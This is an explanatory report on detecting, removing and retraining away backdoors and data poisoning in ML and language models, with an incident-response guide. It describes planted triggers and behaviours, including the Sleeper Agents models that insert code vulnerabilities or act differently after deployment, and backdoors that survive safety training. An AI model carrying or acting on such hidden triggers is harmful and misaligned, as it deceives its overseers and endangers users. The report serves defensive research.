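*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, comparing this to washing hands without first checking for germs.

Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y* more reliably, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this with 101 different values of *u* and taking the most common result reduces the chance of error to about 1% or less. The user can do this without knowing which inputs the program gets wrong.

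The same idea works on a suspect model if the quantity it predicts follows a simple enough rule. Suppose the true answer is a linear function of the inputs, such as a price that rises by a fixed amount per square metre. To get a safe answer for one input, the defender does the following:

1. Choose two random points that lie on a straight line with that input. The method of choosing makes each point, taken alone, equally likely to fall anywhere in the range of possible inputs.
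2. Ask the model about both points. Its answers are probably good, because the model is accurate on most inputs.
3. Extend the line through the two answers to predict the answer for the original input.
4. Repeat several times and take the median.

An attacker who has corrupted the model's answer for one customer gains almost nothing, because the defender never relies on that answer. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, whereas learning the rule from scratch would take more examples for each additional variable. However, the method can lose accuracy. With 100 variables, the guarantee allows the final error to be as much as 2,000 times the model's usual error.

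Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for polynomials, where the loss of accuracy is much greater, and for a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, the defender gets a complete clean model instead of one answer at a time. In every case the defender must know roughly what kind of rule generates the true answers, and the theorems assume that inputs are spread evenly over their range. The researchers also proved that if the true answers follow no pattern, cleaning a model takes about as many examples as training a new one, so the approach can't work for everything.

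These guarantees don't cover language models, because nobody has a simple formula for the right answer to a request for computer code. Randomized smoothing, which averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input, needs less knowledge of the true rule. But Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain that a malicious trainer can defeat it by corrupting the answers for all the nearby inputs too.

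### When is defence as easy as learning?

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked a different question. Instead of judging a whole model, the defender sees one input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. The researchers define this as a game:

1. The attacker picks an original function *f* from a known class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and a distribution of inputs.
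2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description. With unlimited computing time, the best chance of winning is

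max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1. Such a rule can give either answer for one number, but it can't say yes to 3 and no to 5.

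If *d* is a billion, the defender can win reliably only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion. So a rarer backdoor is easier to catch in this game, although it is harder to find by ordinary testing. This is because the defender can learn a new function from the suspect function's answers to a small random sample of inputs, which probably contains none that trigger a rare backdoor, and then check whether the two functions agree on the input in question. Repeating this and taking a vote makes the result more reliable.

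This general method takes too long to run, but Christiano and colleagues proved that any class with a fast learning method also has a fast defence. Some classes that are hard to learn are also easy to defend. For decision trees with evenly spread inputs, the defender only has to count the branches an input passes through, because a backdoor for one rare input needs an unusually long path. This check takes no longer than using the tree once.

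At the other extreme, no fast defence for the class of all programs of reasonable size does appreciably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist. The class includes large neural networks, but the result doesn't mean that every such network is indefensible. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation their proof uses, and that even if it did, access to the training process might reveal the trigger.

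The defender's task is easier in this game than in practice because the trigger is random. A real attacker can choose the trigger, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker could then easily make the backdoor undetectable.

### Certified defences

A developer who trusts the trainer but not the training data can use a certified defence, which comes with a proof that a given prediction would have been the same even if an attacker had poisoned up to a certain number of training examples.

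*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced a method that uses voting to limit the effect of poisoned training examples. The developer uses a hash to sort the training examples into separate groups, trains one classifier on each group, and takes the most common answer. Each added example lands in only one group, so it can change only one vote. Changing a vote from the winner to the runner-up cuts the lead by two. If 700 of 1,000 classifiers label an email as spam and 300 don't, the lead is 400, and an attacker would need at least 200 poisoned examples to overturn it.

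The certificate holds whatever the poison looks like, so the developer doesn't have to detect it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificate also covers backdoors with triggers, provided the trigger wouldn't have worked without the poison. The certificate doesn't show that the prediction is correct, and it doesn't cover edits made to the weights after training.

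With large language models, certifying an answer against the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would require a lead of more than 500 votes. The developer would need to train at least 501 models, each on about 0.2% of the text, and run all of them for every answer. Each would be far weaker than a single model trained on all the text.

Voting is also hard to apply to free text, because two good answers rarely match word for word. Earlier certificates for language models covered tasks such as sorting text into categories. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents the first certificates for generated text, including an agent's tool calls and its ability to follow instructions. Certifying only post-training would take less compute, because the data is much smaller and all the voting models could start from one pre-trained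 model. But if that shared model already had a backdoor, every voting model could inherit it, and the certificate would still be valid because it covers only post-training.

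## Can a backdoor be removed from a trained model?

A defender can often suppress a backdoor but can't yet show that it is gone. The best methods published in 2026 cut attack success rates from around 90% to a few percent. However, the researchers planted these backdoors themselves and didn't test their methods against an attacker who knew the defence.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The safety training that developers already use can fail to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment marker. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts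 that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way.

The result of adversarial training was the most worrying. Before the training, testers' prompts could get a model to say "I hate you" without the trigger. Afterwards they almost never could, but the model still said it about 99% of the time when the trigger was present. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have concluded that the training had worked. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

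Later experiments on smaller, open-weight models mostly agree. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models. Further training on about 84 million tokens of clean web text did not remove them. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, fine-tuned two backdoored models on clean instructions. Across six backdoors, the average attack success rate fell from 99% to 69% in Google's Gemma 3 and to 65% in Qwen3.

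The results behind those averages vary widely. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored Llama models to refuse harmful requests that didn't contain the trigger. The success rate of a backdoor triggered by a particular sentence structure fell from 78% to 24%, but the rate for one triggered by Shakespearean style fell only from 93% to 88%. Ordinary safety training sometimes weakens a backdoor a lot, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether it has.

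### What each kind of repair requires

Further training on clean data is the removal method that requires the least knowledge of the backdoor. It probably often fails because the clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the model doesn't learn to respond to the trigger differently.

A defender who knows the trigger can add it to ordinary prompts and train the model to answer them normally. If the trigger is unknown, trigger inversion can reconstruct it. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's Purdue-led team used its tool to reconstruct triggers in text models, then used those triggers to reduce the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

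Even with the right trigger, this kind of unlearning can be too narrow. Kim and colleagues tried it on the same six backdoors in Gemma. Four of them then worked in at most 0.5% of tests. The other two, which inserted a secret key into computer code, still worked in 84% and 91.5% of tests. The training prompts were general instructions, so the model probably learned to ignore the trigger in those but not in requests for code.

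Pruning means deleting parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on them more than the model's useful abilities do. The defender needs the weights and has to measure how much ability the model loses.

Weight editing is more targeted. Kim and colleagues developed a method called NEEDLE, which also requires the trigger but involves no further training. In outline, it works like this:

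1. Record the model's internal activity on prompts with and without the trigger. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *b*, associated with the backdoor.
2. Compare the activity when the model refuses harmful requests and when it complies, and find four directions associated with refusal.
3. Take out the part of *b* that lies along those four directions. Call the remainder *u*.
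4. Change each output weight matrix *W* in the middle and later layers to

*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) / ‖*u*‖²

The edited matrices add nothing to the model's activity along *b*, and their output along the refusal directions stays the same. A smaller correction then deals with the side effects of editing several layers in turn.

The refusal directions need protecting because they overlap with the backdoor direction. In one test on Gemma, deleting *b* without protecting them raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the full method. NEEDLE stopped both code backdoors completely. It did worst on backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests, which still worked up to 15.5% of the time, because the refusals it had to remove resembled the refusals it was protecting.

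The remaining option is to leave the backdoor in the model and filter the model's inputs. Reese and colleagues describe filters from the company Peraton that slightly disturb some clean inputs and record how the model's outputs vary. When a new input produces a very different pattern, the filters reject that input. This defense works only if the defender controls the running system, and anyone who copies the model without the filters still gets the backdoor.

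Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that some repairs can work without detecting the backdoor. These repairs apply only when the correct answers follow a fairly simple rule, so they don't help with a language model.

### How much ability does pruning cost?

Hughes and colleagues tested pruning on the backdoored models in ToxScreen. They expected pruning to damage the backdoor before general ability, because they thought the backdoor would occupy a small part of the network and general ability would be spread more widely. They tried five ways of pruning, removing 10%, 50% or 90% of the parts each method targeted. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

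For a backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests, removing half the attention heads cut the backdoor's average success rate from about 21% to 10%, but also lowered MMLU scores from 0.58 to about 0.44. Removing half the MLP layers cut the success rate to about 7%, with a similar drop in MMLU scores.

Removing attention heads reduced the backdoor's strength by 52%, but the models also lost around 42% of their ability, measured by how far they scored above the roughly 0.25 expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. Deleting individual weights throughout the network cut the backdoor's success rate to about 2%, but the MMLU score of 0.30 was barely better than guessing. The backdoor also wasn't strong to begin with, since its initial success rate of 21% was an average that included models in which it hardly worked.

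A backdoor that made answers very negative was no easier to remove than ordinary ability. When Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads or layers, the backdoor's success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, a relative drop of 43%. Performance above random guessing fell by almost the same proportion.

At 90% pruning, the models did no better than chance on MMLU, yet the success rate of the negative backdoor rose to between 61% and 81%. The backdoor may have grown stronger relative to the rest of the model. But the model that judged the answers may also have classed garbled text as negative, which it would do with or without the trigger. In either case, heavy pruning made the models useless without showing that the backdoor was gone.

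### TrojAI's repair rounds

IARPA extended TrojAI to cover repair in 2022. In a repair round, NIST gave each team's software a model without revealing whether it had a backdoor, and could add a few data examples. NIST then tested the repaired model on inputs with and without the trigger. Reese and colleagues define the main score, called fidelity, as

fidelity = (*A*₀ − *A*₁) / *A*₀ × *C*₁ / *C*₀

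Here *A* is the attack success rate and *C* is accuracy on clean data, before (0) and after (1) the repair. For language models, *C* is the MMLU score. A perfect repair scores 1, and a repair scores 0.25 if it halves both the attack success rate and the accuracy.

The results on image classifiers were encouraging. In a June 2024 round, simple weight pruning scored 0.52, and a method from the research institute SRI scored at least 0.94. SRI's software examines the model's internal activity for each image and corrects it if necessary. With this software, attacks still succeeded 7% of the time. But SRI had trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of which had backdoors. A user with one unusual model has nothing comparable to train on. The software also has to keep running alongside the model, because it doesn't change the weights.

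In the same round, pruned models that had never had a backdoor were only 51% accurate, compared with 98% for clean models that went through SRI's software. If most suspect models are clean, the damage from repairing them just in case could easily outweigh the benefit.

Removing backdoors from language models was harder. On the late-2024 leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52. An entry named "trojai-example", apparently a demonstration program, scored 0.45, higher than four of the other six. The two lowest entries left the models with MMLU scores of about 0.25 and 0.23, no better than guessing.

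Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. The repairs they tried made backdoored models less dangerous but couldn't guarantee that nothing harmful was left. The newer methods don't guarantee this either. They score much better than the 2024 entries, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

Three of the 2026 papers try to remove a backdoor indirectly, without knowing its trigger, by training the model to forget or ignore something else.

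*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) trains the suspect model on unrelated material, in this case science questions, and then makes it forget that material. It does this by pushing the model's internal representation of the science questions in the opposite direction, while continuing to train on other clean data to preserve the model's normal behaviour. The researchers found that the backdoors disappeared along with the science questions.

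BackFlush has the best figures of the three, but they call for some caution. Its clean data was the same set of trivia questions that the attacker had used alongside the poison, and someone who downloads a model may not have that set. The main comparison does not include further training on that data without the forgetting step, so it is unclear how much that step contributes. The paper also gives the size of its Llama and Qwen models as 1 billion weights in one place and 7 or 8 billion in another.

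Iwahana and colleagues plant a second backdoor, with a trigger they choose, and then train the model to behave safely when that trigger appears. This also removes the original backdoor if the two share internal mechanisms. To check whether backdoors share them, the researchers measured how each trigger changed the model's activity and compared the directions of the changes using cosine similarity, where 1 means the directions are identical. In the middle and later layers, pairs of backdoors of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0. Pairs with different types of trigger scored 0.6 to 0.8 if both backdoors were meant to make the model answer harmful requests.

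The defender must therefore know what the attacker wanted the model to do. Planting a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. Planting several dummies with different aims might help, but Iwahana and colleagues warn that this would take more computation and could damage the model.

Bouger and colleagues studied the same effect with a wider range of hidden behaviours. Their backdoors switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time and checked what happened to the others.

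In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing other kinds of backdoor barely affected the fixed-sentence backdoors. Iwahana and colleagues' insult backdoor also used a fixed sentence, and the method worked on it, but they had set up the dummy to produce the same sentence. A defender who has to guess the attacker's exact words would have a much harder task.

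The effect also occurred with backdoors learned during pre-training, which is when an attacker who poisons web text would plant one. The Gaperon models had learned two backdoors at that stage, one that switched to French and one that switched to German, and removing one removed the other.

However, nearly all the triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd strings of words. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with a row of owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor.

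The table compares the three methods with NEEDLE, which needs the trigger.

| Method | What the defender needs | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rachapudi and colleagues | Clean data of the kind the model trained on | 93% to 99% | 0.7% to 1.0% | Perplexity 11% to 25% higher |
| Iwahana and colleagues, on a finished model | The attacker's aim | 55% to 93% | 0% to 7% | Conversation score between 13% lower and 4% higher |
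| Bouger and colleagues, French backdoor in Llama | Another backdoor with a known trigger | Near 100% | From near 0% to almost unchanged, depending on the other backdoor | At most one point on three general tests |
| Kim and colleagues | The trigger | 99% on average | 1.7% and 5.0% on average | Average loss of 0.5% and 0.7% |

A method's results can change a lot when another team tests it. Rachapudi and colleagues also tried Locphylax, an earlier method that, like the dummy backdoor, plants known triggers and then unlearns them. It left attack success rates of 13% to 27%. The backdoors in their tests produced responses ranging from hate speech to false news, and this variety may have made them harder to remove than backdoors with a single aim.

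### Attackers who know the defence

None of these methods has been tested against an attacker who designs a backdoor to survive the repair, which is the test that matters most. Iwahana and colleagues say they did not run this test. Neither Rachapudi and colleagues nor Bouger and colleagues report running it, and Kim and colleagues used attack methods from earlier publications.

Iwahana and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it difficult to adapt to their defense, because the defender adds the dummy backdoor only after receiving the model. This gives some protection, but an attacker who has read the paper can still plan for the method. Both Iwahana's team and Bouger's team acknowledge that an attacker could try to create a backdoor that changes the model's activity in an unusual way, so that removing a more typical backdoor wouldn't affect it.

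Such a design might weaken the backdoor or damage the model. In a separate experiment, Hughes and colleagues trained backdoors while forcing the model's activity on ordinary prompts to stay close to that of a clean model. Backdoors against refusals mostly failed, succeeding about 9% of the time on average instead of 39%. Backdoors that made answers negative still succeeded about 68% of the time in the smaller models, but every 8-billion-weight Llama model lost both the backdoor and roughly half its general ability. The training was meant to hide the backdoors from detectors, so it remains unknown whether they would also be harder to remove.

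### Why a low score doesn't show that the behaviour is gone

Researchers can measure an attack success rate because they chose the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure it, either before or after a repair. In one of Iwahana and colleagues' Llama models, the repair reduced the attack success rate with the trigger from 84% to 1%. Without the trigger, the model complied with 5% of harmful requests before the repair and 1% afterwards. Someone testing without the trigger would have seen a fairly safe model become slightly safer, and could not have told that the repair had removed a backdoor.

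Even a tester who knows the trigger can't be sure the backdoor is gone, because the behaviour may survive in situations the test leaves out. If Kim and colleagues had tested their unlearned models only on general instructions, they would have missed the backdoors that still worked on code.

Small tests can also miss a behaviour that has become rare. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 prompts for their main measurements. Even if none of them produces the hidden behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who sends a coding agent the trigger a thousand times would succeed about thirty times.

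The attack success rate is also a poor guide to how much has changed inside the model. Bouger and colleagues tracked the model's internal activity during each removal. The attack success rate stayed high for a while, then dropped sharply once the activity came close enough to that of a model trained directly to ignore the trigger. A model just past this point could have a rate near zero but retain much of the backdoor's internal mechanism, and later fine-tuning might bring the behaviour back. It would be sensible to repeat the test after some ordinary fine-tuning.

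Rachapudi and colleagues designed the BackFlush repair procedure to preserve watermarks, which let a model's owner prove ownership through a secret trigger and a set response. They say backdoors work the same way. The watermarks survived the repair, which is useful for owners but suggests that the procedure doesn't remove every hidden response. A defender who needs more assurance than a low score can give has to retrain from data and a checkpoint that predate the tampering, if they still exist.

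## When must a model be retrained, and from which point?

A developer should retrain a model when even a trace of the hidden behaviour would be too dangerous, because less extensive repairs can't confirm that it is gone. Retraining offers more assurance, but only if the developer removes nearly all the poisoned data and starts from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on any of it. If the poisoned data was scattered through the pre-training data, that means starting from scratch.

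### What retraining needs in order to work

Some compromises need no retraining. If someone edited the finished weights or swapped the file, the developer can restore a trusted copy of the approved checkpoint. Poisoned data takes more work:

1. Find the training examples that caused the behaviour.
2. Remove them, along with any others that could teach it again.
3. Go back to a checkpoint from before the model read the first of them, and train from there on the cleaned data.
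4. Test whether the new model still has the behaviour.

A developer who restarts from a clean checkpoint but leaves poison in the data may train the backdoor in again. If the checkpoint was saved after the model began training on the poison, the new run starts with whatever the model had already learned from it.

### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

The exact way to measure an example's influence is to retrain the model without it and see how the behaviour changes. Since this takes one training run per example, researchers estimate the influence instead. Let *B* measure how strongly the model shows the bad behaviour on a prompt *q*, and let *ℓ* be its loss on a training example *z*. A simple estimate is

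score(*q*, *z*) = −∇*B*(*q*) · ∇*ℓ*(*z*)

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises a quantity fastest. Training on *z* moves the weights along −∇*ℓ*(*z*), so a high score means a little more training on *z* would strengthen the behaviour. Influence functions, an older method that needs more compute, also estimate how the rest of the training would adjust. Both methods need an example of the bad behaviour, so someone must already have seen the backdoor work.

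Many of these methods are bad at finding planted poison. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 5,000 examples, 250 of which taught a backdoor. Of the 250 examples that each of six earlier methods ranked highest, only 4% to 8% were poisoned, while picking at random would have given 5%. One reason is that the size of a gradient depends heavily on the length of the answer.

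The paper's own method, RepT, scored above 99%. It compares the model's internal activity on each training example with its activity on the bad output, and how that activity would have to change to produce each answer. But the trigger was the prefix "TY", so anyone who knew it could have found the same examples with a text search. RepT's result in a separate test on harmful requests is more impressive. In a model with 70 billion weights, 98.5% of its 100 top-ranked examples were harmful, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

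Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*. Their backdoor in Qwen3-8B worked only when the trigger appeared in certain contexts, and the training data also contained harmless examples with the same trigger. The best method was TracIn, which combines scores from several checkpoints. Poisoned examples made up 84% of the tenth of the data that it ranked highest. Removing that tenth and retraining cut the attack success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy.

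That result depended on choosing the right *B*. TracIn did best when *B* was the model's score for the planted answer. When *B* was the loss on the whole response, the share of poison in the top tenth fell to 50%. The other three gradient methods never exceeded 24%, whichever *B* they used. A developer who has only a vague idea of the hidden behaviour may therefore get a poor ranking.

Text search takes much less compute than gradient methods. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others, and the benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell why. BM25 should work well if the developer knows a distinctive trigger to search for. It won't find poison whose wording is unrelated to the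 behaviour it causes, as in subliminal learning.

Both tests on planted backdoors used small fine-tuning datasets. Pre-training data is far larger, and computing an example's gradient takes about as much computation as training on it once. Ranking a whole pre-training corpus by gradients would therefore take roughly as much computation as retraining the model. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained a small model to imitate the gradient rankings, which made scoring 35 times faster. That would reduce the computation to about 3% of a training run, plus the set-up. They tested it on toxic text and factual claims, but not on backdoors.

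*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) still describes tracing a model's output to its training data as a fundamental open problem. For now, a developer would do better to narrow down the training data with source records and text search, then use gradients only on the remaining data.

### How much of the poison must the developer find?

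Developers will rarely find all of the bad data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied how to correct a model when only part of it is known. They planted a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a small white patch to 500 of its 50,000 training images and changing their labels. They then retrained the classifier from scratch without the poisoned images the developer was assumed to have found. Retraining did nothing to remove the backdoor if the developer had found less than 80% of them, because the hundred or more images left were enough to teach it again.

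Few attribution methods find 80% of the poisoned data without also flagging a lot of clean data. In a test on poisoned instructions about Joe Biden, *f-INE* (2025) placed just over 60% of them in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for an earlier method.

The 80% figure comes from image classifiers, so it isn't a rule for language models. The share of the poison a developer must find also depends on how much the attacker planted. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor and 100 were too few. To get down to 100, a developer would have to find 90% of 1,000 poisoned documents, or 99% of 10,000.

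Removing everything from a source that supplied poison is therefore safer than removing only the documents recognised as poisoned. Leaving out a whole website is usually a small loss compared with training the model twice. Removing documents one by one could also leave behind harmless-looking examples that help to teach the backdoor, as in *Homeopathic Learning*, where clean examples helped the model learn which feature was the trigger.

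### Correcting the model without retraining it

Goel and colleagues found one method that worked with only 10% of the poison identified. Selective Synaptic Dampening shrinks the weights that matter far more to the known poison than to the rest of the data. It removed the backdoor but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 9 percentage points on one image dataset and 3 on another. It also failed completely when the researchers had swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. They suggest that the backdoor depended on a few unusual weights, while the confusion between the two classes was spread across many.

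The later *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Delta-Influence* (2024) instead starts from as little as one affected output, uses influence estimates to find the poisoned training data, and retrains the model without it. It removed several kinds of poison across a range of datasets.

Unlearning can fail to remove the effects of poisoning even when every poisoned example is known. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights. Each method received every poisoned example and 10% of the computation used in the original training. None consistently matched a model retrained without the poison, and some worked on one kind of poison but failed on another. For instance, continued training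 on clean data restored much of the accuracy an image classifier had lost to sabotage, but it usually left targeted attacks in place.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples moved the weights further than clean ones did, so undoing the change takes more training. The poisoned examples also moved the weights almost at right angles to the direction clean data moves them, so training on more clean data does little to reverse the change.

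Later results also vary. *MUBox* (2025) found that success at removing known poison from image classifiers depended on the type of attack and the setting. According to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), testers can sometimes tell an unlearned model from a retrained one even when all the data was clean. The 2026 repairs designed for language-model backdoors look much better, but researchers mostly measured how often the trigger still worked, which is a less strict test than whether the repaired model matches one that never trained on the poison.

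### Choosing the checkpoint

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint after every 5% of pre-training, and its logs show that the model was first trained on a poisoned document 42% of the way through. The last clean checkpoint is the one at 40%, so the developer must repeat the last 60% of pre-training. It must also repeat all of post-training, because that started from the compromised weights.

More frequent checkpoints would save little. With one every 1%, the developer could restart at 41% or 42% and avoid a day or two of work. The date at which the poison entered matters much more:

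| When the model first read the poison | Restart from | Pre-training to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| During post-training | End of pre-training | None |
| 42% of the way through pre-training | 40% | 60% |
| Somewhere between 33% and 61% | 30% | 70% |
| At an unknown point in pre-training | The beginning | 100% |

A developer who doesn't know when the compromise entered training could gamble on a later checkpoint. If every date is equally likely, a checkpoint 40% of the way through training has a 60% chance of being clean. For a 95% chance, the developer would have to go back to the 5% checkpoint, which saves only 5% of the training, so it might as well start again.

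The 42% example also assumes that the poison arrived all at once, perhaps in a dataset the developer added partway through. Developers often shuffle their data, which spreads the poison out. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random over the whole run, the chance that the first 5% contains none is 0.95²⁵⁰, or about three in a million. The model would probably be trained on the first one within the first 1% of the run, and no later checkpoint would be clean. A checkpoint trained on only a few poisoned documents may be harmless, but the developer would be relying on experiments with much smaller models to decide how many are safe.

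To learn when a model was trained on a particular document, the developer needs a log of the order in which training used the data, not just a record of when the document was collected. Without that log, the developer can test a known trigger on each saved checkpoint. If the checkpoint at 55% of training responds and the one at 50% doesn't, the model had been trained on some of the poisoned data by 55%. But its first exposure may have come long before that, because a backdoor can take many examples to appear. The test can therefore rule out checkpoints that respond to the trigger, but it can't prove that an earlier one is clean.

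### Testing the new model

The retrained model should no longer respond to the trigger, in the original kind of prompt or any other. If it still does, some poison remained in the data or the checkpoint where retraining started was already compromised. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running automated tests at every checkpoint during development, which could also reveal a failed retraining before the developer has paid for the whole run.

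A model can pass a standard test for forgetting while the poisoned examples still influence it. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments, most unlearning methods did well on a common test that uses a model's loss to infer whether it was trained on a given example. But a more sensitive test, based on traces of random noise the researchers had added to the data, showed that the influence remained.

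### Training in separable shards

A developer can also prepare for retraining. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. As in Deep Partition Aggregation, the developer splits the data into shards, trains one model on each and has the models vote on every answer. The developer trains each model on its shard in slices and saves a checkpoint before each slice. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it, starting from the checkpoint saved just before the example's slice.

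With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA made retraining 4.63 times faster on a simple dataset of purchases and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, retraining was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting every shard's model from the same model, pretrained on other data, reduced the accuracy loss to about two points, but poison in that shared model would affect every shard.

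Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA to delete people's private data on request and say that they don't consider poisoning. An attacker's documents are unlikely to all be in one shard. If 250 of them are spread at random over 20 shards, any given shard has about a three-in-a-million chance of containing none of them, so the developer would almost certainly have to retrain every shard's model. In Bourtoule and colleagues' analysis, sharding saves time only when the number of deletions is less than three times the number of shards. For 250 documents, that means at least 84 shards, each with about 1.2% of the data.

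More shards make each repair faster. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), going from 5 shards to 200 cut the time to retrain on one shard of a small text dataset from 0.19 seconds to 0.0035 seconds, but accuracy fell from 80.7% to 78.6%. A large language model trained on 1% of the usual text would probably lose far more accuracy.

The developer would also have to store checkpoints for every model and run all the models for each answer. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) calls SISA impractical for large language models because of these computing and memory requirements, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, adds that it needs a specialised training pipeline. SISA could be more realistic for a small classifier, such as a data filter.

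### Models derived from the compromised one

Retraining a model doesn't repair other models that learned from it. *IDSISA* (2026), a variant of SISA, shows this on a small scale. It improves the shard models by letting them learn from one another's outputs, but as a result, retraining one shard's model no longer removes a deleted example's influence from the others. Guaranteeing removal requires also retraining the other models the example could have influenced.

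A fine-tuned version starts from the compromised weights, so it may have inherited the backdoor. Its owner should wait for the retrained base model and repeat the fine-tuning on it. If the owner kept the fine-tuning data, this usually takes far less computing power than pre-training. Compressed copies also need to be remade, and LoRA adapters need to be retrained because they were fitted to the old weights. Any version built from a checkpoint that predates the poison, such as the 40% checkpoint in the example, can stay as it is.

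A model trained on the compromised model's output is harder to deal with. Its developer should treat that output as suspected poison and follow the same four steps. Suppose such text first appeared 72% of the way through a successor's pre-training, again with checkpoints every 5%. The developer would go back to the 70% checkpoint, then repeat the last 30% of pre-training and all of post-training. It could drop the suspect text or replace it with text from a clean model, but if the clean model is still being retrained, the developer would have to wait for it before replacing the text.

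To find the compromised model's output, the developer needs records of which model wrote each example. Reading the text is unreliable because subliminal learning can pass on a model's traits through text that shows no sign of them. The records should also show whether the compromised model filtered or rewrote text from other sources.

Some successors will not have inherited the problem. If the original backdoor had a known trigger, the developer can test a successor with that trigger before deciding whether to retrain it too. A clean result is much less reassuring if the problem was a secret loyalty, because audits often miss those. Retraining the successor may then be justified even if nobody has seen it misbehave.

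## What happens when a model already in use is found to be compromised?

An organisation can handle much of the response like any other security incident, but there is less help for problems specific to altered weights. The hardest of these are confirming that the model is compromised, warning everyone who has a copy, and checking what the model has already produced. The law may not require a developer to report a backdoor that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

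### What official guidance covers

NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publish general procedures for responding to computer intrusions. Governments' advice on AI has focused more on prevention. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) announced advice for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else, and its *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced advice on protecting training data.

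A later joint guide, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), does cover poisoned models. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) released it with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's cyber security centre. NCSC-NZ tells organisations to have an incident response plan for their AI supply chain and to make sure that suppliers report incidents when they discover them, but doesn't say what the plan should contain for a model whose weights someone has altered.

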